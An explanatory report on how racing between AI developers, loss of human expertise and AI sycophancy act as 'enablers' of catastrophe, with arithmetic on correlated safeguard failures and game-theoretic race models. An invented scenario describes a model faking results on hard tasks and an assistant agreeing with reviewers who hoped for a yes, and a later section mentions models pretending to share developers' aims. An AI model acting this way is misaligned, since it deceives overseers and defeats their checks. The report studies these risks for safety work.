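# Enabler risks in AI catastrophe: how racing, loss of expertise and sycophancy raise other risks

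## What is an enabler risk?

An enabler risk is a condition that makes other risks more likely or more severe, though it seldom causes a catastrophe by itself. Some writers call it a risk factor or a risk amplifier. The idea comes from the study of threats to humanity as a whole. Researchers studying the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to how people build and rely on AI systems. Three examples are competition between developers or between states, the loss of human skill as AI takes over the work, and the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear.

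In this report, a catastrophe is harm to a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity later recovers. Definitions vary a little. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population and reserve "existential" for a loss from which humanity could never recover.

### Hazard, safeguard and enabler

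Suppose a company has trained a model to write software, and the model sometimes fakes the result when a task is hard. The company planned eight weeks of testing, but managers cut this to two after hearing that a rival will launch within the month. The engineers who review the model's code have let AI tools write their own code for years, and they can no longer follow what they are reading. Short of time and unsure of themselves, they ask an AI assistant whether the test results look sound. They make it clear that they hope for a yes, and the assistant says yes. The company releases the model, and several power utilities start using it.

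The flawed model is the hazard, meaning an event or system that could cause harm if nothing stops it. The safeguards are the tests, the code review, the second opinion and any way the utilities have of switching back to their old software. The enablers are the conditions that weakened the safeguards, which were the rival's launch, the reviewers' lost skill and the assistant's habit of agreeing. If the model had been sound, none of these conditions would have hurt anyone that day. Even the flawed model might have caused no harm if it had gone through eight weeks of tests and the reviewers had been able to read the code.

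*Racing dynamics* occur when competing developers or states sacrifice safety for speed because they fear falling behind. *Expertise atrophy*, or deskilling, occurs when people lose skills, or never acquire them, because AI does the work. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or please its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

A direct risk, by contrast, is a way that AI itself produces the catastrophe. Most discussion concerns two such risks, misalignment and misuse. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The model that fakes results is a small example. The fear is that a far more capable system would pursue unintended aims on a scale that people could not reverse, an outcome researchers call loss of control. Misuse means that somebody deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example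 by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, judge it and correct it. It can prevent misalignment from leading to harm, but all three enablers in the invented case weaken it.

### How an enabler acts

An enabler can increase the number of hazards. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the example of proliferation. As powerful AI spreads, more people and groups are in a position to misuse it. Even a system that is useless for weapons adds to the danger if it speeds up AI research, because more groups can then build the most advanced models, and a joint pause becomes harder to arrange.

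An enabler can also weaken safeguards. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a chain that starts with a race between companies. One company saves money on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. The race weakened the security around the system but did not create that person's intentions.

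An enabler can also make a harm worse or longer-lasting once it has begun. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that if armed forces compete to field more powerful and more independent AI weapons, a loss of control kills more people than it otherwise would. How long the harm lasts matters as much. Grey and Segerie describe a society that hands so many tasks to AI, one sensible decision at a time, that it dismantles the skills and institutions it would need to switch back when the systems fail.

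A single condition may raise other risks in all of these ways. According to Grey and Segerie, racing lets dangerous capabilities reach malicious users before security is ready, leaves less time to catch misaligned systems, and pushes AI into critical infrastructure before society has adapted. Their example of the last effect is finance, where trading algorithms spread before there were adequate circuit breakers and contributed to flash crashes.

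The damage to safeguards deserves the closest look because safety planning relies heavily on having several of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, explains the principle of defence in depth, which is to build independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still hold. For example, vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect, but together they greatly reduce infections.

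How much protection several layers give depends on whether they are independent. In the invented case, the company seemed to have three layers, but the rival's launch shortened the tests, left the reviewers less time and pushed them to rely on the assistant when they might have asked a colleague. Engineers call a condition that makes several safeguards fail together a common cause. It can raise the chance of disaster far more than looking at each layer separately would suggest. Bengio and colleagues caution that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against risks that arise from how society as a whole takes up AI.

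### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the concept its current form in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines existential risks as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That covers extinction, and also a collapse or tyranny from which humanity could not recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates Ord's definition of an existential risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduces humanity's ability to respond to one. The standard example is war between great powers. The fighting itself might leave most of humanity alive but push governments to build, and perhaps use, weapons that would kill most people.

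Ord explained the reasoning at length to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. People usually divide the total risk by threat, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. One can also ask how far the total would fall if there were no chance of a great-power war this century. Public health statisticians have long asked this kind of question. They count deaths from cancer and from heart disease, but they also estimate how many deaths of every kind would be avoided if nobody smoked.

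Ord guessed that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the century. He put the total risk at one in six, so this would lower it by more than a percentage point. On his estimates, great-power war contributes much more than asteroids do, although an asteroid could end humanity by itself and a war probably could not. Ord also described *security factors*, which reduce the total risk, and suggested that better education might be one.

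His definition names two routes, while the account above has three, because his covers only existential catastrophe, which is close to all-or-nothing. A weaker response can turn a survivable disaster into an existential one, so its effect is counted as a higher probability of existential catastrophe. *Existential risk factor*, an entry in a reference work on the Effective Altruism Forum, accordingly defines the term by probability alone. The account above also includes recoverable disasters, so it must count severity separately. A two-day blackout and a two-year blackout are both recoverable, but the longer one does far more harm.

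Writers on AI first treated AI itself as the enabler. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing systems, without human-level intelligence, could increase older dangers such as nuclear war. They built on a classification by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who had added structural risk to accidents and misuse. Structural risk arises when an AI system causes harm by changing its surroundings. In one of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's examples, the belief that a rival power is pulling ahead in AI, whether or not it is true, may feed an arms race that discourages safety precautions and makes international agreement harder. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a forum post from the same year, gives this pattern its own category, in which AI makes conflict more likely and conflict then weakens the capacity to deal with everything else.

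Later work, such as that of Hendrycks and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, treats AI as the danger and looks for the conditions that bring it about. They sort catastrophic AI risks into four sources (malicious use, an AI race, organisational failings and rogue AIs) and briefly discuss how these are connected. One of their scenarios is a feedback loop that begins when a research team in a careless company mistakes general progress in AI for progress in safety. The resulting models arrive sooner, which intensifies competition and leaves even less effort for keeping the models under control.

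Two years later, Barnett and Scher separate the outcomes to avoid from the factors that affect them. They list four outcomes: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and the lock-in of a harmful regime. They also list three factors that worsen these outcomes (racing, proliferation and dangerous new technology) and four that reduce them (global cooperation, security, the ability to slow down or halt, and research on alignment). These last four are essentially Ord's security factors under a plainer name.

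Grey and Segerie use the word "amplifiers" and name five: race dynamics, accidents, indifference, failures of collective action and unpredictability. They say all five operate independently of any particular AI capability or way of failing. That is a useful test, though accidents fit it awkwardly because an accident can be the harm itself.

### Where the lists disagree

Racing, lost expertise and sycophancy do not have equal standing in this literature.

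| | Racing | Lost expertise | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One of four sources of risk, and a cause of others | "Enfeeblement", a possible result of rapid automation | Described without the name, under deception by AI |
| Barnett and Scher | First of three factors that worsen risk | Not among the factors | Not among the factors |
| Grey and Segerie | First of five amplifiers | "Enfeeblement", a systemic risk in its own right | Not among the amplifiers |
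| Bengio and colleagues | A market failure that hampers risk management | A systemic risk, under threats to human autonomy | A brief mention under the same heading |

Every source discusses racing. Bengio and colleagues do not count competition as a risk, but they treat it as an enabler without using that term. They give it a prominent place among the reasons AI risks are hard to manage, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

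Writers mostly treat lost expertise as the final harm, picturing a humanity that can no longer run its own affairs. Treating it as an enabler requires a more modest claim, that people who have lost a skill will miss faults in the AI that now does the work. Bengio and colleagues record the argument that weaker human judgement could impair the oversight of AI in critical sectors. But they call such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and note that researchers have no good methods for detecting or measuring them. The link from skill to oversight is therefore the weakest part of the case at the outset, even though it looked natural in the story of the reviewers.

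Sycophancy is rarely treated as an enabler. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest. In discussing deception, they observe that people reward AI systems for answers that seem right, and so sometimes reward false answers that match their own false beliefs. They worry about where this leads once the systems know more than their users. The other lists of factors omit sycophancy. That doesn't show it is harmless, but anyone who wants to treat it as an enabler like racing has to build the argument almost from scratch.

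Such differences perhaps don't matter much. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a number of these schemes and finds their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Some schemes don't use enablers at all. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the familiar picture of a sudden, decisive takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which several AI risks compound and cascade over time until society collapses. Enablers fit either picture, but someone who calls racing an enabler is making the narrower claim that racing allows a particular danger to occur.

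### Does the category sort anything?

A stronger objection than untidy lists is that the label doesn't distinguish between risks if nearly all of them are both direct and enabling. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an exchange on the same forum, makes this objection in two parts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

Calling Y a risk factor for X seems to mean that X is more probable given Y, or Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X). Multiplying both sides by Pr(Y) gives Pr(X and Y) > Pr(X) Pr(Y), and dividing that by Pr(X) gives Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y). So if Y is a risk factor for X in this sense, X is also a risk factor for Y.

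Probabilities alone can't establish which of two risks is the enabler, because each raises the probability of the other. In an invented example, 40 of 100 model releases happen during a race and 10 of the 100 are unsafe, including 8 of the 40 released during a race. Knowing that a release happened during a race doubles the probability that it is unsafe, from 10 per cent to 20, and knowing that it is unsafe also doubles the probability that it happened during a race, from 40 per cent to 80.

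Some threats could be either a risk or a risk factor. Climate change might end civilisation by making the Earth unable to support complex societies, or it might only leave people more exposed to other threats. A pandemic could also do either. Suppose a pandemic kills much of humanity and a war then destroys what is left of civilisation. Most people would call pandemics risks and wars risk factors, yet here the war came last, and it isn't clear that this alone makes it the real risk.

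According to the reply in the same exchange, the mathematics is correct but does not settle the matter. Correlation is symmetrical, so probabilities alone do not show which of two things causes the other. The direction of causation shows when somebody intervenes, an idea the reply takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the example of the 100 releases, if races cause unsafe releases, a treaty that ended the races would bring the unsafe share down towards the level seen outside races, which is 2 in 60, or about 3 per cent. If a regulator instead pulled every unsafe model off the market, the developers could go on racing as before.

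Calling something an enabler is a causal claim, and a count of how often two things occur together cannot establish it. For example, if companies that race release more unsafe models, perhaps they are just more careless and would release those models anyway. The figures would look the same as if racing were the cause, but a treaty against racing would not prevent the releases.

The reply to the examples is that "factor" makes sense only relative to a framing. Someone who works on biological threats treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan may treat bioterrorism as one, and neither is wrong. The label describes a causal role in one chain of events, much as "catalyst" describes what a substance does in one reaction without ruling out other roles. On this reading, most of the disagreement in the table disappears.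 Hendrycks and colleagues can count racing both as a source of risk and as something that feeds other sources, and lost expertise can be both a bad outcome and a reason a faulty system isn't caught.

Sycophancy and lost expertise also do direct harm. A chatbot that agrees with everything may reinforce a vulnerable user's delusions, and a doctor who is out of practice may miss a tumour that the software also missed. These harms would deserve attention even if neither condition contributed to a catastrophe.

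The objection defeats the attempt to sort risks into two bins once and for all, but not the causal use of the category. A practical worry remains, because with a little ingenuity almost anything can be described as an enabler. Ord called the idea dangerous because people who care about catastrophe might drift into general good works that everyone already supports and neglect the specific problems that few people work on. A factor may be real but small, or it may be large but affected by so many things that no single effort changes it much. Robert Wiblin, interviewing him, added that stories in which several things go wrong tend to grip people, although every added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

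Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think that work on existential risk has concentrated too much on targeted fixes such as technical research on control. They want more attention to the diffuse, indirect effects of other risks, whereas Ord feared that diffuseness. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how specific the claim is. "Competition makes AI more dangerous" is too vague to act on or refute. "Competition shortens the testing of new models, and shorter testing lets through faults that longer testing would have caught" specifies which safeguard competition weakens, and people can check each half.

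## How much can one factor raise the chance of catastrophe?

Once a claim specifies which safeguards an enabler weakens, simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much the weakening could matter. Harm needs a hazard, and it needs every safeguard in the way of that hazard to fail. For a single route to harm:

Pr(harm) = Pr(hazard) × Pr(every safeguard fails, given the hazard)

If the safeguards fail independently, the last term is the product of their separate failure rates. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of building a dangerously flawed model, and each of three safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop it. The chance of harm is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000.

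Suppose an enabler doubles all four numbers. The chance of harm becomes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is 0.08 per cent, or 1 in 1,250. The risk is sixteen times as high because the four doublings multiply. Even an enabler that raised each number by a fifth would roughly double the risk.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to exaggerate an enabler's effect. Doubling one of the four numbers only doubles the risk, but assuming that racing makes all four somewhat worse can produce a frightening multiplier. Because the answer depends heavily on how many of the numbers someone assumes the enabler affects, each assumed effect needs its own evidence.

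The product also applies only to routes on which every safeguard would have to fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards against AI catastrophe could fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against multiplying all the factors together as a universal rule, because a single zero would make the total risk zero. That would be wrong for misuse, because a test that catches disobedient models does nothing to stop a user who wants a model to follow harmful instructions exactly. Estimating total risk therefore requires calculating each route separately, with some allowance for overlap between them.

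Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss afterwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and humanity has a 90 per cent chance of recovering from it. The chance of a catastrophe without recovery is then 0.1 per cent. If people lose the skills they would need to rebuild, and the chance of recovery drops to 80 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe without recovery doubles to 0.2 per cent, although catastrophe itself is no more likely.

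### When safeguards fail together

The figure of 1 in 20,000 assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but an enabler can make them more likely to fail together. For example, the company might be racing a rival in one period out of five, when each safeguard fails 40 per cent of the time. In the other four periods, each fails 2.5 per cent of the time. Each safeguard's average failure rate is still 10 per cent, since 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 10.

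During a race, all three safeguards fail together 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Outside a race they almost never do. Over all periods, they fail together about 1.3 per cent of the time, nearly thirteen times the 0.1 per cent found by multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates. The gap widens with each added safeguard.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if conditions never vary | All fail, if one period in five is bad | Ratio |
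|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.28% | 13 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.20% | 205 |

Extra safeguards therefore help less than they seem to. Calculated from averages, a fourth safeguard would stop 90 per cent of whatever gets past the other three, but it stops only 60 per cent during a race, when nearly all the joint failures happen.

The hazard may also be more likely during a race. If the chance of a flawed model is 15 per cent during a race and 2.5 per cent otherwise, the average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of harm rises to 0.19 per cent. That is 38 times the original 0.005 per cent, even though every average in the calculation is unchanged.

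Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare safety techniques that fail independently with techniques that always fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. In the second case, a developer would be better off with a single technique that failed 1 per cent of the time.

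Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in nuclear power stations, which keep duplicate pumps, valves and generators so that a spare can take over if one fails. In a common-cause failure, the same cause makes both the original and the spare fail. Contaminated fuel can disable every emergency generator at once, and a wrong figure in a calibration procedure can leave several relief valves set incorrectly. Both examples come from *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999), a notice in which the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, summarised fifteen years of such events. The NRC uses the term "coupling factor" for whatever makes a group of components vulnerable to the same cause, such as a shared design or maintenance routine. It lists the 1979 Three Mile Island accident among those that involved common-cause failures.

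Between 1980 and 1995 the NRC recorded 131 common-cause events among emergency diesel generators, against 1,346 independent failures. For air-operated valves the counts were 191 and 505, and for batteries and chargers 60 and 1,260. The common-cause counts include partial failures, so they overstate how often a whole group stopped working. But even a small share of common-cause failures can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose each of two generators fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If 5 per cent of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about six times in 10,000, and the shared cause accounts for five of the six.

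Staff errors caused few of the events in the NRC's records, but they caused a larger share of the complete failures than of the partial ones. In one case, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency generators at once for a chemical test. The NRC observes that such errors often defeated the procedures meant to prevent trouble. The enablers in AI are more like these errors than like a mechanical fault such as a worn pump seal, because a deadline or a loss of skill affects the people who run the safeguards.

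The nuclear record is also encouraging. Staff discovered most of the events during inspections, when they found a defect in one component, checked its duplicate and found the same defect there. The yearly rate of complete common-cause failures declined steadily over the period. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, the NRC now raises its estimate of the chance that the duplicates will fail. Similarly, if a reviewer at a software company approved faulty code because an AI assistant had endorsed it, the company should suspect every other review that relied on the assistant.

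*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write and check software, offers a way to measure the problem. Call the chance that the builder makes a certain mistake in a given situation *b*, and the chance that the checker misses it *t*. Verification standards implicitly multiply the averages of the two. But if the situations that trip the builder also trip the checker, the true rate of undetected mistakes is higher:

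average of *bt* = (average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when *b* and *t* tend to be high in the same situations. A "coincident-failure ratio" summarizes this. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means they coincide more often than independent failures would. The ratio can fall below 1 if designers make the checker strong where the builder is weak. A checker may be independent of one builder but not of another. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer counts as an independent check.

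Nobody has yet measured how far the main techniques for aligning AI would fail together, but Dung and Mai try to work it out by argument. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that cost developers least, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, share almost all their weaknesses. For example, most of them could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend that it shared its developers' aims. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses are expensive, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for them, because a company that did might fall behind. If they are right, racing pushes developers towards safeguards that fail in the same circumstances, as well as making each safeguard worse. The doubling example leaves out the first of these effects. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory"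 and give no probabilities for actual systems.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100 per cent

When several enablers contribute to a risk, the shares attributed to each can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a thousand with neither of two enablers present, 2 in a thousand with either one alone, and 6 in a thousand with both. Removing either enabler lowers the chance from 6 to 2 in a thousand, a fall of two thirds, so the two shares add up to 133 per cent.

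The two shares add up to 133 per cent because some of the risk needs both enablers. If neither enabler ever prevents harm, one of the six chances in a thousand would exist without either enabler, one comes from the first alone, one comes from the second alone, and three arise only when both are present. Removing either enabler eliminates those three, so they count towards both shares. Removing both enablers lowers the risk by five sixths.

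Kenneth Rothman introduced a model of causation in 1976 that is now standard in epidemiology. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. Pearce and Vandenbroucke's *Educational note* (2020) quotes Rothman's definition of a cause as something that "initiates or permits" the events leading to an effect. Enablers count as causes under this definition because they permit those events. For example, a shortened test can complete the set of conditions under which a model's flaw does damage, even though the test did not create the flaw.

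Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the model with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75 per cent) and drinking for 8 (67 per cent). Rothman and Greenland also describe a 1970s dispute over a claim that workplace exposures caused as much as 40 per cent of all cancer. Some critics added up the shares for other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and concluded that much less than 40 per cent was left for the workplace. That argument was invalid, whatever the true figure was, because one case can have several causes and so the sum of the shares has no upper limit.

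With AI too, racing could account for 80 per cent of the risk while lost expertise and sycophancy account for more than 20 per cent between them, because a catastrophe may need more than one of these factors. The factors do not have to act at the same time. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives the example of a person who smokes at around the age of twenty, works with asbestos decades later and develops a lung cancer that would not have occurred without both. Similarly, a profession could lose its skills during a decade without a race and suffer for it only when a race began.

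Overlap also means that an enabler has no fixed strength. In the example of the two enablers, adding the first doubles the risk when the second is absent (from 1 to 2) and triples it when the second is present (from 2 to 6). More generally, Rothman and Greenland argue that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are in the population. A claim such as "racing triples the risk" is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the safeguards and other enablers in place. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that interactions between AI harms could make the total much worse than the sum of its parts. He notes that anyone dividing up that total must avoid double counting, and he does not estimate the total himself.

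Overlapping shares make it easier to reduce the risk, because removing any one component prevents every catastrophe that needed it, however large the other shares are. For example, phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, appears wholly genetic, but a suitable diet can prevent the disability.

Nobody can simply switch off something like competition, so comparing risk with and without it is a crude measure. In *The Precipice*, Ord compares the total existential risk when a factor is at its lowest achievable level, its present level and its highest level. The difference in risk between the present and lowest levels measures how much the factor now contributes, and the difference between the highest and present levels measures how much worse things could become. For anyone who can change the factor only slightly, what matters is how much a small change from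 the present level would alter the risk, which may be quite different from what those larger differences suggest. For example, a treaty that restored the last few weeks that companies cut from their testing would achieve most of what ending competition would if almost all the harm from racing came from losing those weeks, but very little if the harm came from having rivals at all.

Ord made a similar comparison for humanity's response as a whole. His estimate of the total risk assumes that people will take the dangers seriously, and he guessed that the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual.

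### Where published multipliers come from

"Risk Interaction Network", a page on the online reference work Longterm Wiki, states that racing multiplies the technical risks of AI by 2 to 5. This range isn't absurd, because racing would have that effect in the four-number example if it made each number 20% to 50% worse.

But the page's references do little to support its range. Many of the links lead to home pages instead of particular studies, and at least one cited paper is about an unrelated subject. The range may be a reasonable guess, but the citations make it look like a research finding.

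A multiplier also means little without the baseline it applies to. Five times 0.005 per cent is 0.025 per cent, which is still a small risk, while five times 30 per cent is 150 per cent, which is impossible. Combining multipliers widens the range of uncertainty. If three enablers each had a multiplier of 2 to 5, multiplying them together would give anywhere from 8 to 125. This would also assume that each enabler has the same strength regardless of the others, which the example of the two enablers shows need not be true.

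Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, treat competition as one of several routes to catastrophe. They write the risk from this route as a function of the AI's capability, its access to outside systems, the competitive pressure and the weakness of the safeguards. They do not define the function's exact form, assign calibrated scores or estimate a probability of extinction, because nothing yet connects such scores to real frequencies.

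Leaving the function undefined doesn't help governments and funders decide how much effort racing deserves compared with other problems. Ord faced the same difficulty and published numbers that he described as rough best guesses, which readers can discount as they see fit. A guess presented that way is more useful than no estimate, and far less misleading than a guess with irrelevant citations attached.

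### What a real estimate would need

An estimate would first have to define the catastrophe, the setting and the time period, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. It would then need a figure for each part of the formula. For racing, that means how often companies produce dangerously flawed models, how often each safeguard misses them and how often all the safeguards miss the same one. Researchers would need these figures at different levels of competition, and some reason to think that competition caused the differences, such as a rule that eased the pressure on some companies but not others.

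The joint failures are the hardest part to measure. Suppose researchers plant known flaws over many different periods and count how often all three safeguards in the earlier example miss one. After a hundred trials they would expect at most one or two joint failures. If the true rate were 1.3 per cent, they would have more than a one in four chance of seeing none, and might wrongly conclude that the safeguards were independent. In a thousand trials they would expect about one joint failure if the safeguards were independent and about thirteen if they shared the bad periods, which is enough to tell the difference.

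The timing of the tests matters as much as their number. A company that tested its three safeguards only in calm periods would find that each failed 2.5 per cent of the time, and would calculate that all three fail together once in 64,000 cases. The true figure, with races included, is once in 78. Companies have the least time for such tests during a race, so they are likely to miss the measurements that matter most.

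Even good data may not cover the worst case. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes an accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, during electrical tests in September 2008. A fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. The laboratory then revised the scenario and strengthened its protection. There might be no such chance to correct the risk analysis after a catastrophe that struck a large part of humanity. Estimates for AI must therefore rely on smaller failures and near misses, and on an argument that the largest failures would happen in the same way.

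## Why would competing developers take risks that none of them wants?

The calculations so far assume that a race makes developers less careful. That needs explaining, because a catastrophe would ruin the developers too, and some of them say they would rather go slower. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

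The usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this explanation but disputes it, arguing that racing endangers the racer too and makes the opponent more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In a prisoner's dilemma, promises to slow down don't work without enforcement, because each side gains by racing even if it believes the other's promise. But if each side races only because it expects the other to, a credible promise might stop them both.

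Formal models help to separate these cases because building one requires stating what each developer wants, knows and can do. Nobody has fitted the models below to the behaviour of real AI companies, so their numbers illustrate mechanisms and are not forecasts.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later work still cites it, usually in its 2016 journal version. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the other teams took.

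The number µ measures how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, teams' abilities can differ by ten points, while dropping every precaution gains a team one point. If µ is 0.5, cutting corners can outweigh any difference in ability.

The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. It doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

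Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. On the other hand, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and those wins have now become more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives:

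s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams take complete precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Adding teams lowers *s* because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness.

With µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
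|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Less enmity between the five teams makes them safer, however much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. More surprisingly, they are always safest when they know nothing about either. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information can't react to either situation.

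Extra teams can even reduce the danger in one narrow case, when ability matters a great deal (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. The risk is then 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. It falls because only the less able teams cut corners, and the most able of five teams is rarely one of them.

### Racing for a prize not worth winning

In *Racing to the precipice*, precautions slow a team down directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model speed and safety as competing for a firm's limited resources. The more a firm devotes to speed, the better its chance of reaching AGI first, but the less it has left for safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

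They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but that above this size firms race even though they expect a loss.

In an invented example, each firm is equally likely to win, and success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 160, whether or not it took part. With two firms and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each firm expects to gain 8 (0.8 × 100/2 − 0.2 × 160). With five firms and a 40 per cent risk, each expects to lose 52 (0.6 × 100/5 − 0.4 × 160). Even a firm that was certain to come first would expect to lose 4, so all five would be better off if nobody built the system.

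But a firm that withdraws alone gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe. If the risk stays at 40 per cent, the firm expects to lose 64 instead of 52. Withdrawing would leave it better off only if that cut the risk below 32.5 per cent. Dziuda gave the same reason in an account of the work from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that the catastrophe would hit the firm anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it may therefore be sincere. They may also have a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm slow down without falling behind its rivals.

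More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. They also lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if the market is smaller than the critical size, but raise it if the market is larger. Impatience may explain the reversal. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon, and skimps on safety partly to avoid waiting. Extra resources shorten the wait, so the firm has less reason to skimp. A firm that expects to lose from AGI would welcome a delay, which gives it some reason to hold back, but less when well-funded rivals will build AGI soon anyway.

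### When greater danger stops the race

The firms in this example need outside help to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without it. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. The capability frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Danger depends on *D*, the distance of the frontier above the threshold:

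λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives. It may jump by λ₀ as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. A second part, φ, starts at zero and can grow as the frontier moves past the threshold, though each further step adds no more than the one before. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate of up to α, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at a rate of up to β, which is smaller than α.

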